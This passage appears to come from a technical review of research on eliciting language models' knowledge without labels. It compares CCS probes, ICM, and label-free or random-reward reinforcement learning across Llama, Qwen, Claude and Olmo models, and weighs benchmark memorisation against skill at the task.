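| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 0.26 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 0.49 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 0.18 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | no supervised gain |

CCS was less accurate than zero-shot answering on RoBERTa and T0. The T0 result is weak evidence about CCS, because T0's developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The shortfall on RoBERTa is real but small, and it may be due more to the probe than to the model. When Burns and colleagues instead used the direction along which the paired activations differed most, they reached 65.7% on RoBERTa, slightly above its zero-shot score. On T0 the same method reached 65.3%, much worse than CCS. Which models fall short of zero-shot therefore depends partly on the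 probe. Averaged over the models other than T0, the two methods were only about one point apart. This fits the suggestion in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency term in its loss may matter little.

The type of architecture doesn't explain the differences between models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are both encoders, and Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same dataset of logical inferences, yet CCS was 16 points more accurate on DeBERTa. Supervised training may help. CCS scored 82.1% on UnifiedQA, a T5 model trained further on question answering, and 71.5% on T5 itself. But on T5, CCS recovered a larger share of the gain that labels would have given, because T5's own answers were poor and left more room for improvement. On GPT-J, the closest of the six models to a modern base model, that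 share was only about a quarter.

One of the best-known claims about CCS, that it stays accurate when a prompt misleads the model, also rests on a single model. A prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly to 83.8%. The prefix barely changed the answers of most other models, so their results don't test the claim.

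### Later probing studies

Much of the later work on CCS examines one model in depth. For example, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports accuracy on nine datasets for Llama 2 7B. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies CCS to a wider range of models, 16 in all, with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. It uses pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups and measures how well the probe separates the two.

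Probes did much better on large models. Sadiekh and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of every model. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, probes reached at least 75% accuracy on 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. But the seven large models are all recent decoders from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series, while the nine small ones are older models such as BERT and GPT-2, some of them encoders. Size, age, architecture and training data all change together, so these results don't show whether size caused the gap.

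In their comparison, the median accuracies of encoders and decoders differed by only 0.9 points. However, the layer counts in that comparison match only the small models, and the probe rarely worked on small models of either kind. The medians may therefore be similar because both groups scored near chance.

The effect of instruction tuning is easier to isolate, because the study includes base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Sadiekh and colleagues report higher accuracy and less variation for the instruct models, with accuracy above 80% for Gemma 2 9B Instruct. This doesn't establish that instruction tuning makes truth easier to find, because developers usually train instruct models to avoid harmful statements, and that training may have taught the models the distinction that the probe looks for.

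Wen and colleagues ran both CCS and ICM on their own benchmarks. CCS scored 67% to ICM's 77% at judging solutions to GSM8K problems, 63% to 91% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 53% to 68% at choosing the better of two replies from the Alpaca dataset. ICM led even though the CCS figures are for whichever layer and reading did best. These results don't show how well probes work in general. In a January 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that on several other datasets CCS did about as well as a probe modelled on ICM's mutual predictability. They also report that the ICM-style probe often came very close to a probe trained with labels.

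### ICM on Llama and Claude

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks. Accuracies are in per cent, and the starting scores are approximate.

| Task | Base model | Start | ICM | With labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 8B | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 0.97 |
| Alpaca | 70B | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 1.16 |
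| Author's gender | 70B | 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 0.95 |

The share above 1 on Alpaca reflects label quality, since one crowd worker labelled each training example, whereas four people voted on each test label. In the last task, the model reads two blog posts and picks the one more likely to be by a man. Human annotators scored 60%, so a method that matches labelled training at 80% recovers an ability beyond theirs. The model's own labels also made better training data than labels from GPT-4o, a much more heavily trained OpenAI model. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave only 81.9% on TruthfulQA.

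ICM on a base model also beat the official Llama chat models by a large margin. This result is weaker than it sounds because the chat models answered without examples and, as far as Wen and colleagues know, had no direct training on these tasks. It shows that ordinary chat training leaves some ability unused, but it doesn't test whether ICM works better on a base model than on a chat model.

In the first account of their work, Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Anthropic's Claude models, in a setting closer to commercial practice. They used ICM labels to train Claude 3 Haiku as a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model by RL against those scores. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better reply, the reward model beat its counterpart trained with human labels. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model also favored the assistant over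 the one trained with human supervision.

In the current version of the paper, Wen and colleagues repeat the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet and a variant of ICM for long texts. This variant fine-tunes the model on some of the labels to predict the rest, instead of putting them all in the prompt. The new assistant only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good.

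### What simple techniques recover

The high shares above suggest that ICM recovers information that would otherwise have to come from labels. Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of the gain requires ICM, using the same tasks and models (Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and 70B for the rest). They first found that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was enough to recover 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and prompting with many correct labels. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of prompting with correct labels.

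Random labels carry no information about which answers are true, so a model can learn from them only what the task looks like and which words to answer with. Much of the gap must therefore come from the base model's trouble with the format. Low starting scores similarly inflate the share for some Qwen models in label-free RL.

The prompts of Wen and colleagues made this problem worse because they ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a starting score of about 75%, compared with about 65% for Wen and colleagues, perhaps because of such differences. Training with correct labels brought the score to about 78%, a gain of 3 points rather than the 15 that Wen and colleagues found.

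The best simple method tested adds two steps. The model labels a batch of examples, and for each question, the answer it is most confident in becomes True and any answer that contradicts it becomes False. These labels then serve as examples in the prompt for the next batch. Prompting this way recovered 83–100% of the gap. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on such labels recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

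These shares hold for training sets of about 2,000 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many, and fine-tuning on correct labels gave roughly 10 points higher accuracy with about 30,000 examples. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues think that the larger runs teach the model something new, which no elicitation method could match. They didn't run ICM at that size. If it stayed at 77.0% on GSM8K while training with labels rose by 10 points, its share would fall from 0.96 to 0.72. A share near 1 on 2,000 examples therefore doesn't rule out further gains from more labels.

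The simple methods may be more dependable than ICM. Using the official code and the same settings, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They add that all their results come from favorable conditions, with balanced data and no feature more prominent to the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines harder conditions.

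### Does ICM work better on larger models?

Very few of these studies vary only a model's size or only its family. The computing time required is probably one reason, since labelling those 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end Nvidia processors. The cleanest comparison is between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which three of the ICM studies include.

Wen and colleagues found that ICM on TruthfulQA fell moderately short of training with correct labels at 8B and roughly equalled it at 70B, which they take as evidence that ICM improves with the ability of the base model. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA forces all answers to a question that share a true label to receive the same predicted label. A model that is sure of one answer can then get the others right without being able to judge them. This leak of label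 information may help a larger model more, since it will more often be sure of at least one answer. The leak probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because dropping the rule lowered ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) provide a second comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which used ICM to label moral judgements. On ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios from several moral frameworks, the 70B model's labels were about 12 points more accurate than the 8B model's. The larger model was also more accurate before ICM, and its gains were no larger. On utilitarian comparisons of which situation is more pleasant, the 8B model rose from 52% to 60% and the 70B model from 76% to 82%. On questions of duty and justice, the 8B model rose from about 58% to 80%, and the 70B model from just under 80% to 94%.

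Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran the widest comparison, with two sizes from each of three families. They asked whether a model can answer as a particular group would, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a party. The base model labelled example questions with ICM, and the instruct version of the same model then answered new questions with those examples in its prompt, so the study tests ICM's labels rather than fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 70B, the labels worked as well as real survey answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, an international set of survey questions, accuracy for the 13 countries they selected was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with real answers. On OpinionQA, an American set, accuracy for the groups they selected (Democrats, Republicans and Independents) was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with real answers.

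Format probably matters less in these results, because an instruct model can already answer such questions without being shown how. In a control experiment that supports this, Mahbub and colleagues shuffled ICM's labels so that they were just as accurate but less coherent, and the model's accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA fell to its level without examples. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments on base models, by contrast, even random labels brought large gains.

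The effect of scale varied by task. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70B model recovered the full gain from real answers, while the other five recovered roughly half to two-thirds. On Persona-Tailoring, where the model picks the reply that a certain type of user would prefer, the smaller model in every family gained more than the larger one. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that scale helps only on the harder tasks. But the Persona-Tailoring result compares raw gains, and the smaller models may have gained more only because they started lower.

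The model pairs outside the Llama family don't isolate the effect of size well. The larger Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the 14B model does. For OLMo 3, the 32B instruct model comes from a later release than the 7B one.

Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies. With ICM's labels, the average score on RewardBench rose from 0.69 for Haiku to 0.79 for Sonnet. But ICM's labels did slightly better than human labels on Haiku and worse on Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet with human labels reached 0.66. The stronger model apparently learned something from the human labels that its own labels lacked. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the gap between label-free training and training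 with labels closed as the model grew. The two Claude models also belong to different generations, so size is not the only difference between them. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to outperform human supervision on future models with broadly superhuman abilities.

### Differences between families

ICM's success doesn't depend on Qwen, since most of the evidence for it comes from Llama. Qwen dominates the results for label-free RL but has no obvious advantage with ICM. In the one study that includes Qwen3, neither Qwen model matched Llama 3.1 70B's full recovery on GlobalOpinionQA.

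Differences between other families can be as large as the effect of size within one. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. On everyday moral judgements from ETHICS, ICM raised Mistral from 67% to 96% but Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 86%, although the two models are about the same size and started with almost the same score. On the utilitarian comparisons both ended at 60%, so Mistral's advantage depends on the kind of question. OLMo 2 13B performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B across the benchmark. Parameter count is a poor predictor of these results across families, but the four models differ in too many other ways to identify a better predictor from this study.

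On Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most because it had the lowest starting accuracy, barely above chance, while the 70B version started at about 75%. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is not quite even, because Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned base models on ICM's labels but describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model.

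They also report that ICM had an error rate of 4.1% on statements about human rights, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. Each statement affirms that some group has, or should have, a certain right, and failing to agree counts as an error. A model could therefore score perfectly by marking every statement True, which mutual predictability alone would encourage. The lower error rate is thus only weak evidence that ICM brought out better moral judgement.

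### When the model lacks the concept

ICM failed most clearly on a preference for poems with the word "sun". That test used Llama 3.1 70B, so ICM can fail even with a large model. But no model could predict such an arbitrary preference, so the result doesn't show which ordinary concepts are too weak in which models for ICM to elicit.

In the experiments of Mahbub and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B gave worse answers with ICM-labelled examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. They conclude that the model falls below a minimum level of ability and has too little knowledge of different groups' values for ICM to elicit. Size alone can't be the reason, since Llama 3.1 8B is hardly larger and they report no such failure for it.

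A model that does well on average can still do poorly for some countries. With Llama 3.1 70B on GlobalOpinionQA, ICM substantially improved accuracy for Turkey and Jordan, brought no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that some populations are poorly represented in the pretraining data. For Nigeria, they then gave ICM four true answers, one for the question in each training set about which it was least certain. Accuracy rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when they gave it true answers to randomly chosen questions.

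A single answer per training set is hardly enough to teach a model what Nigerians think. More likely, the model already had much of that information, and the search had settled on a coherent but wrong set of labels. Every search in the experiment used the same random seed, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that some failures blamed on missing knowledge occur because the search doesn't find knowledge the model already has.

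## Two explanations: memorised benchmark answers, or skill at the task

Qwen's lead over Llama in label-free RL comes mostly from mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500, and it doesn't carry over to ICM. Two research groups offered competing explanations for the lead in the summer of 2025. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5 saw the benchmark questions and their answers during pretraining, so even a worthless reward can bring the answers out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, reply that success depends on how good a model already is at the task, whether or not the test questions have leaked.

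If the gains come from memorised answers, they should vanish on problems that are new to the model, but if they come from skill, they should appear on any task that the model can already do fairly well. Both groups rely heavily on random rewards because these carry no information about which answers are right, so any lasting improvement must come from the model itself, the prompts or the training procedure.

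### Completing benchmark questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked questions by cutting each benchmark question off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and letting the model continue the text. A model that has never seen a question will rarely guess the exact wording of the rest. The table gives the percentage of questions that each base model completed word for word from the first 60%.

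| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two AIME rows, from the same competition in consecutive years, are the most convincing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six questions from 2024 and none from the 2025 competition, which was held after the model's release. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench is also too new for Qwen2.5 to have seen.

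A model may have memorised a question without its answer, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct final answer. Shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 2.4% of the time. But the Llama figure is almost uninformative, because this base model solved only 1.6% of the questions when it saw them in full.

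The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B makes a better comparison. On MATH-500, it solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B kept 46% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 74%, which puts the general Qwen model closer to Llama than to the maths model. The gap between the general Qwen model and Llama is wider on AMC, where Qwen2.5-7B kept 56% and Llama kept 17%. Some shortened questions may still contain enough to work out or guess the answer, so even a model that had not memorised the answers could keep some accuracy.

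Memorisation also increases with model size. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen3 base models completed 21.8% of the questions at 4B, 32.0% at 8B and 43.6% at 14B. If label-free training worked better on the larger of these models, greater memorisation of the benchmark could be the whole reason. The post-trained versions completed only 5–7%, but the test probably misses much of what they have memorised, because post-training teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing it.

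### Random rewards on new arithmetic problems

When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with questions in the official chat format and 72.2% with questions in plain text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 40.0% and 67.6%. Much of the apparent learning therefore only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the chat format.

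To test whether mathematical skill could explain the rest, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, a benchmark they call RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in expressions with 1 to 20 operations. One five-step problem is

$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\Big)+81^2,$$

which comes to about 8586.0004. Models almost never get all the decimals right, so a reward for exact answers would nearly always be zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead used a reward that depends on how close the model's answer $a$ is to the correct answer $b$:

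$$r = 1-0.5\cdot\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\cdot\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,600 to the example loses 0.5 for its absolute error and almost nothing for its relative error, so it earns about 0.50.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, testing it on 300 others each time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until a single answer scored higher than the best of 16 answers from before training. Random rewards, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer, made training unstable and brought slight gains at most, which were smaller on the ten-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never beat the best of its 16 answers from before training.

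These results don't rule out mathematical skill as the explanation, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that they do. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than leakage. Long arithmetic requires the model to get every step right, and Qwen's accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. A model that is good at competition problems and poor at ten-step arithmetic would show the same pattern without having memorised anything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also report a contrary result in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where random rewards produced large gains on synthetic arithmetic, which leaked answers can't explain.

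The experiment is also weaker evidence about label-free RL than about random rewards, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues didn't train on RandomCalculation with an ordinary majority vote or a confidence reward. A majority vote is informative whenever the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so it could work on new problems where random rewards fail.

Their remaining evidence for memory is that training changed Qwen's answers to MATH-500 much less than its answers to RandomCalculation. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, its answers before and after training with random rewards scored 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both sets of arithmetic problems. But the contrast was almost the same with correct rewards (0.56 on MATH-500 and 0.23 or less on the arithmetic), so it probably reflects the kind of problem more than the retrieval of stored answers.

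### Looking for stored answers inside Qwen

If Qwen had memorised the answers, it is unclear why it didn't give them before training, and why training with wrong rewards could make it give them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal mechanism by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy trained on spurious rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of question and answer. For Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen pattern as a shortcut from the question to a memorised answer. But sharpening would produce much the same pattern on any problem the model already tends to solve.

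A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers regard as a store of facts. To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. MLP activations restored more than attention activations did. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and several other measurements, they infer that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the result.

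The same procedure restored almost no accuracy in Llama, which they take as confirmation. But spurious rewards had barely raised Llama's accuracy, so there was little to restore, and the comparison adds little evidence.

In a more direct test, Yan and colleagues reset the MLP weights in some layers of the trained model to their original values and measured accuracy on questions they classed as leaked. On those from MATH-500, the trained model scored 98% and the base model 78%. Resetting layers 18–20 lowered the trained model's score to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained, and resetting layers 21–22 removed 6. On MinervaMath, the same two resets removed 16 and 10 of the 38 points gained. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18–20 cut accuracy on 38 such questions from 39.5% to 2.6%.

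These layers matter for the gains but don't produce them alone. When only layers 18–22 kept their trained weights, the 7B model scored 46% on the MinervaMath questions, compared with 50% for the base model. Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as partly distributed over the network.

In a further test, they strengthened or weakened selected neurons in one layer at a time. In layer 18, weakening ten neurons linked to the correct answer lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. The same changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. They then built a detector that weakens neurons in layer 19 only when a prompt looks contaminated. It was triggered by 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to solve, and by none of the 130 questions in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. With the detector on, the model failed 19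 of the 128 questions and still solved the other 109. Either the detector and the weakening miss most of the memorised answers, or the model didn't solve most of the 128 questions from memory.

The main weakness is that Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the base model got it wrong and the trained model got it right. A question can also meet this definition because the model only learned to format its answer or had better luck the second time. The base model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions counted as leaked, even though by this definition it had failed all of them. Unless the two tests used different settings, the base model could usually solve many of these questions.

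A bigger problem is that MinervaMath may not be contaminated. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because spurious rewards raised scores on it so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions in the partial-prompt test. If MinervaMath is clean, the layers Yan and colleagues found also carry gains on new problems and have no special connection with stored answers.

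Yan and colleagues also report a small gain on LiveMathBench, their clean control. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which they attribute to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. They therefore accept that spurious rewards can elicit something besides memory, and their disagreement with the skill explanation is partly about how much these rewards elicit beyond memory.

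### Model–task alignment and the share of the supervised gain

Wu, Wang and colleagues call a model's existing proficiency at a task "model–task alignment" and measure it by pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question are correct, they estimate pass@k for that question as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and average over all questions. With 2 correct answers among 16 samples, for example, pass@1 is 12.5% but pass@8 is about 77%.

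They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics and logic. They trained the models on other mathematics problems for the mathematics benchmarks and on SynLogic puzzles for the logic benchmarks. SynLogic is a generated collection with 35 types of task, and it was also one of the logic benchmarks. The others were BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and KOR-Bench, which is designed to test reasoning independently of prior knowledge. Measured by pass@k, Qwen was strong in mathematics and Llama was weak. Both were strong on the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench and weak on the other logic tasks.

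The table gives starting accuracy in per cent and gains in points. The shares of the supervised gain follow from their figures.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Labels | Majority vote | Share | Low entropy | Share | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +28.6 | 0.95 | +30.0 | 0.99 | +16.7 |
| Qwen, AMC | 31.0 | +31.4 | +27.2 | 0.87 | +26.8 | 0.85 | +14.7 |
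| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | +41.1 | +1.3 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.00 | +8.7 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | +17.5 | −11.6 | −0.66 | −7.7 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +29.2 | 0.53 | +40.0 | 0.72 | +26.4 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2 | +62.4 | −0.9 | −0.01 | +10.0 | 0.16 | +13.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | +5.2 | 0.85 | +5.8 | 0.95 | −5.7 |
| Llama, AMC | 20.2 | +4.9 | +2.8 | 0.57 | +4.8 | 0.98 | +1.1 |
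| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | +20.2 | +0.7 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | +10.5 | −2.7 | −0.26 | −3.8 | −0.36 | −6.5 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +6.8 | 0.44 | +13.2 | 0.85 | +8.8 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4 | +2.4 | −3.2 | −1.33 | +0.8 | 0.33 | +0.8 |

SynLogic is the clearest evidence for the skill explanation. With labels, Qwen gained 41.1 points, so RL can teach it these puzzles, but the majority vote recovered only 3% of that gain. Qwen starts at 1.5%, so its majority answer is seldom correct and the votes mostly reward mistakes. Llama also recovered 3% on SynLogic, while the same Qwen model recovered 95% of the supervised gain on MATH-500. The Qwen family therefore has no general ability to learn without labels.

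Not every row fits the skill explanation. Wu, Wang and colleagues class both models as strong on Counterfactual, yet the vote made both slightly worse. They class Qwen as weak on BBH, although its starting accuracy was higher there than on MATH-500, and pass@k can't be lower than pass@1. Correct guesses may inflate the BBH score, but then pass@k is a poor measure of skill on that benchmark.

These exceptions may arise because the models in this comparison trained on SynLogic puzzles, not on BBH or KOR-Bench. Qwen at first got the SynLogic puzzles wrong so consistently that some batches contained no question with both right and wrong answers. The quality of a vote depends on skill at the training questions, but Wu, Wang and colleagues sort their results by skill at the test questions. On every logic benchmark except SynLogic, the vote's effect comes indirectly from training on puzzles where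 the vote was usually wrong.

They also tried training Qwen with labels on a single mathematics problem. This raised its MATH-500 score by 24.4 points, 81% of the gain from the full training set. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the full gain must come from elicitation of some kind. But the result doesn't show whether the training elicited skill, memorised answers or a better output format.

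### The gap between Qwen and Llama with labels

On MATH-500, the vote raised Qwen's score by 23.4 points more than Llama's, and correct labels raised it by 24.1 points more. The lack of labels therefore did not widen the gap on this benchmark. Llama's share of 0.85 is not far below Qwen's 0.95, and the difference may not be real, because a one-point error in Llama's vote score would change its share by 0.16. EMPO showed the same pattern on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. On AMC, Llama's share was lower with the vote, at 0.57, but it was 0.98 with the low-entropy reward.

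This comparison is seriously confounded because the Qwen model is a base model and the Llama model is instruction-tuned. Llama had already been trained to answer in the expected form, while Qwen could still gain from learning it. Qwen's starting score of 40.8% is close to the 40.0% that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model with the chat format. They measured 67.6% without that format.

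If we count from 67.6%, training with labels added only 3.4 points and the vote added 1.8, or 0.53 of the gain with labels. The model trained on random rewards reached 57.5%, well below the untrained model's score with a plain prompt. Llama's final score with labels, 38.6%, is also no better than the 38.8% that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured for untrained Llama with its chat format. The two groups used different prompts and sampling settings, so these comparisons are rough. Still, they suggest that most of the 24-point gap in gains comes from Qwen's low starting score, which can be explained without memorised answers or skill at the task.

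Leaked answers, like a format problem, can push the share towards 1 if both kinds of training lead the model to output them. Qwen's 0.95 on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that training on a vote would work nearly as well as training on labels for new problems.

### Gains on tasks that have not leaked

Wu, Wang and colleagues rely most on the Operation tasks to argue against the memory explanation. In their partial-prompt test, neither model completed any Operation question word for word, even when given the first 80% of it. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on these tasks by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8, and rewards for incorrect answers raised the scores by 33.6 and 9.6 points respectively. If these gains are real, a model can improve under spurious rewards without having seen the test.

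Another result in the same paper casts doubt on them. In the experiments with a single training example, Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen on one logic puzzle that it never solved. Every sample earned a reward of 0 for all 300 steps, so every advantage was zero, and they note that the model's entropy and answer length hardly changed. Yet the results table lists an Operation score of 69.2% for this run, 42 points above the starting score of 27.2%. A run without a learning signal can't have taught the model that much. Unless the table contains a mistake, the starting score may be far too low, and the 53.6% that Qwen reached with random rewards may not be an improvement.

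Rewarding Llama only for correct format raised its score on Operation by 8.4 points, almost as much as the random reward did, so its gain may have little to do with reasoning.

The group's TTRL experiment is more reliable. The models trained for 30 steps on the test questions, without the answers, so training and testing required the same skill.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B before | After TTRL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before | After TTRL |
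|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 62.1 | 32.5 | 41.2 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 |

Llama gained 23.2 points on Operation, more than Qwen gained on MATH-500. The starting scores are the same as before, but Wu, Wang and colleagues also tracked majority-vote accuracy over 16 samples during these runs. On Operation, it rose from 73.6% to 88.4% for Llama and from 46.0% to 60.0% for Qwen. Each rise occurred within a single run, so a wrong starting score in another table can't explain it. Majority voting already removes some of the random errors in single answers, so the rises also mean that the models got more questions right than their initial majority votes had.

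This is the best evidence in either paper that the success of label-free RL depends on the combination of model and task. It also shows that label-free RL can work without leaked questions, at least with majority-vote rewards. But without a run on the same Operation questions with labels, we can't say what share of the supervised gain majority-vote training recovered.

### Random rewards on Olmo 3

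The test should be cleaner when a model's developers know its training data. The Allen Institute's team ran such a test, which *Olmo 3* describes as a check for contamination. During mid-training, the team had removed documents that shared long runs of words with any benchmark in its evaluation suite. For RL, it assembled about 13,300 mathematics problems and removed those that overlapped with the evaluation data or the model's earlier training data.

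With correct rewards, the Olmo 3 base model improved strongly on AIME 2024 and 2025 within the first few hundred steps. With random rewards, its scores on the team's benchmarks stayed flat or fell. The team concludes that the decontamination worked, because random rewards would otherwise have brought out memorised answers.

That conclusion assumes the memory explanation, so the result can't independently prove it. The result fits the memory explanation well and is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the skill explanation, since Olmo 3 improved quickly once it got correct rewards. But AIME problems are hard, and the model's initial skill at them may have been too low for random rewards to help. The team had also chosen prompts on which the untrained model did well and removed special formatting from the test questions, which left less room for the kind of format gains that account for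 part of Qwen's improvement.

A matching run on a contaminated version of Olmo 3 would distinguish these possibilities, but the team reports no such run. It did compare mid-training with and without the leaked benchmark text, before any RL. The model trained with the leaked text scored higher on several benchmarks but lower on GSM8K, even though all of GSM8K had leaked into the data. The team suggests, following developers of another open model, that the leaked copies had a different format from the test. A model can thus have seen a whole benchmark without benefiting from it. Memorised answers might stay hidden in this way until RL changes how a model writes, though nobody has shown that this happened in Qwen.

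### Why pass@k can't settle the question

Memorisation explains well why Qwen can complete MATH-500 and AIME 2024 questions. It also gives a reason why random rewards help Qwen on old benchmarks but don't help Olmo 3. It can't explain Llama's 23-point gain on Operation. Skill at the task explains that gain and both models' failure on SynLogic, but not why random rewards did nothing for Olmo 3.

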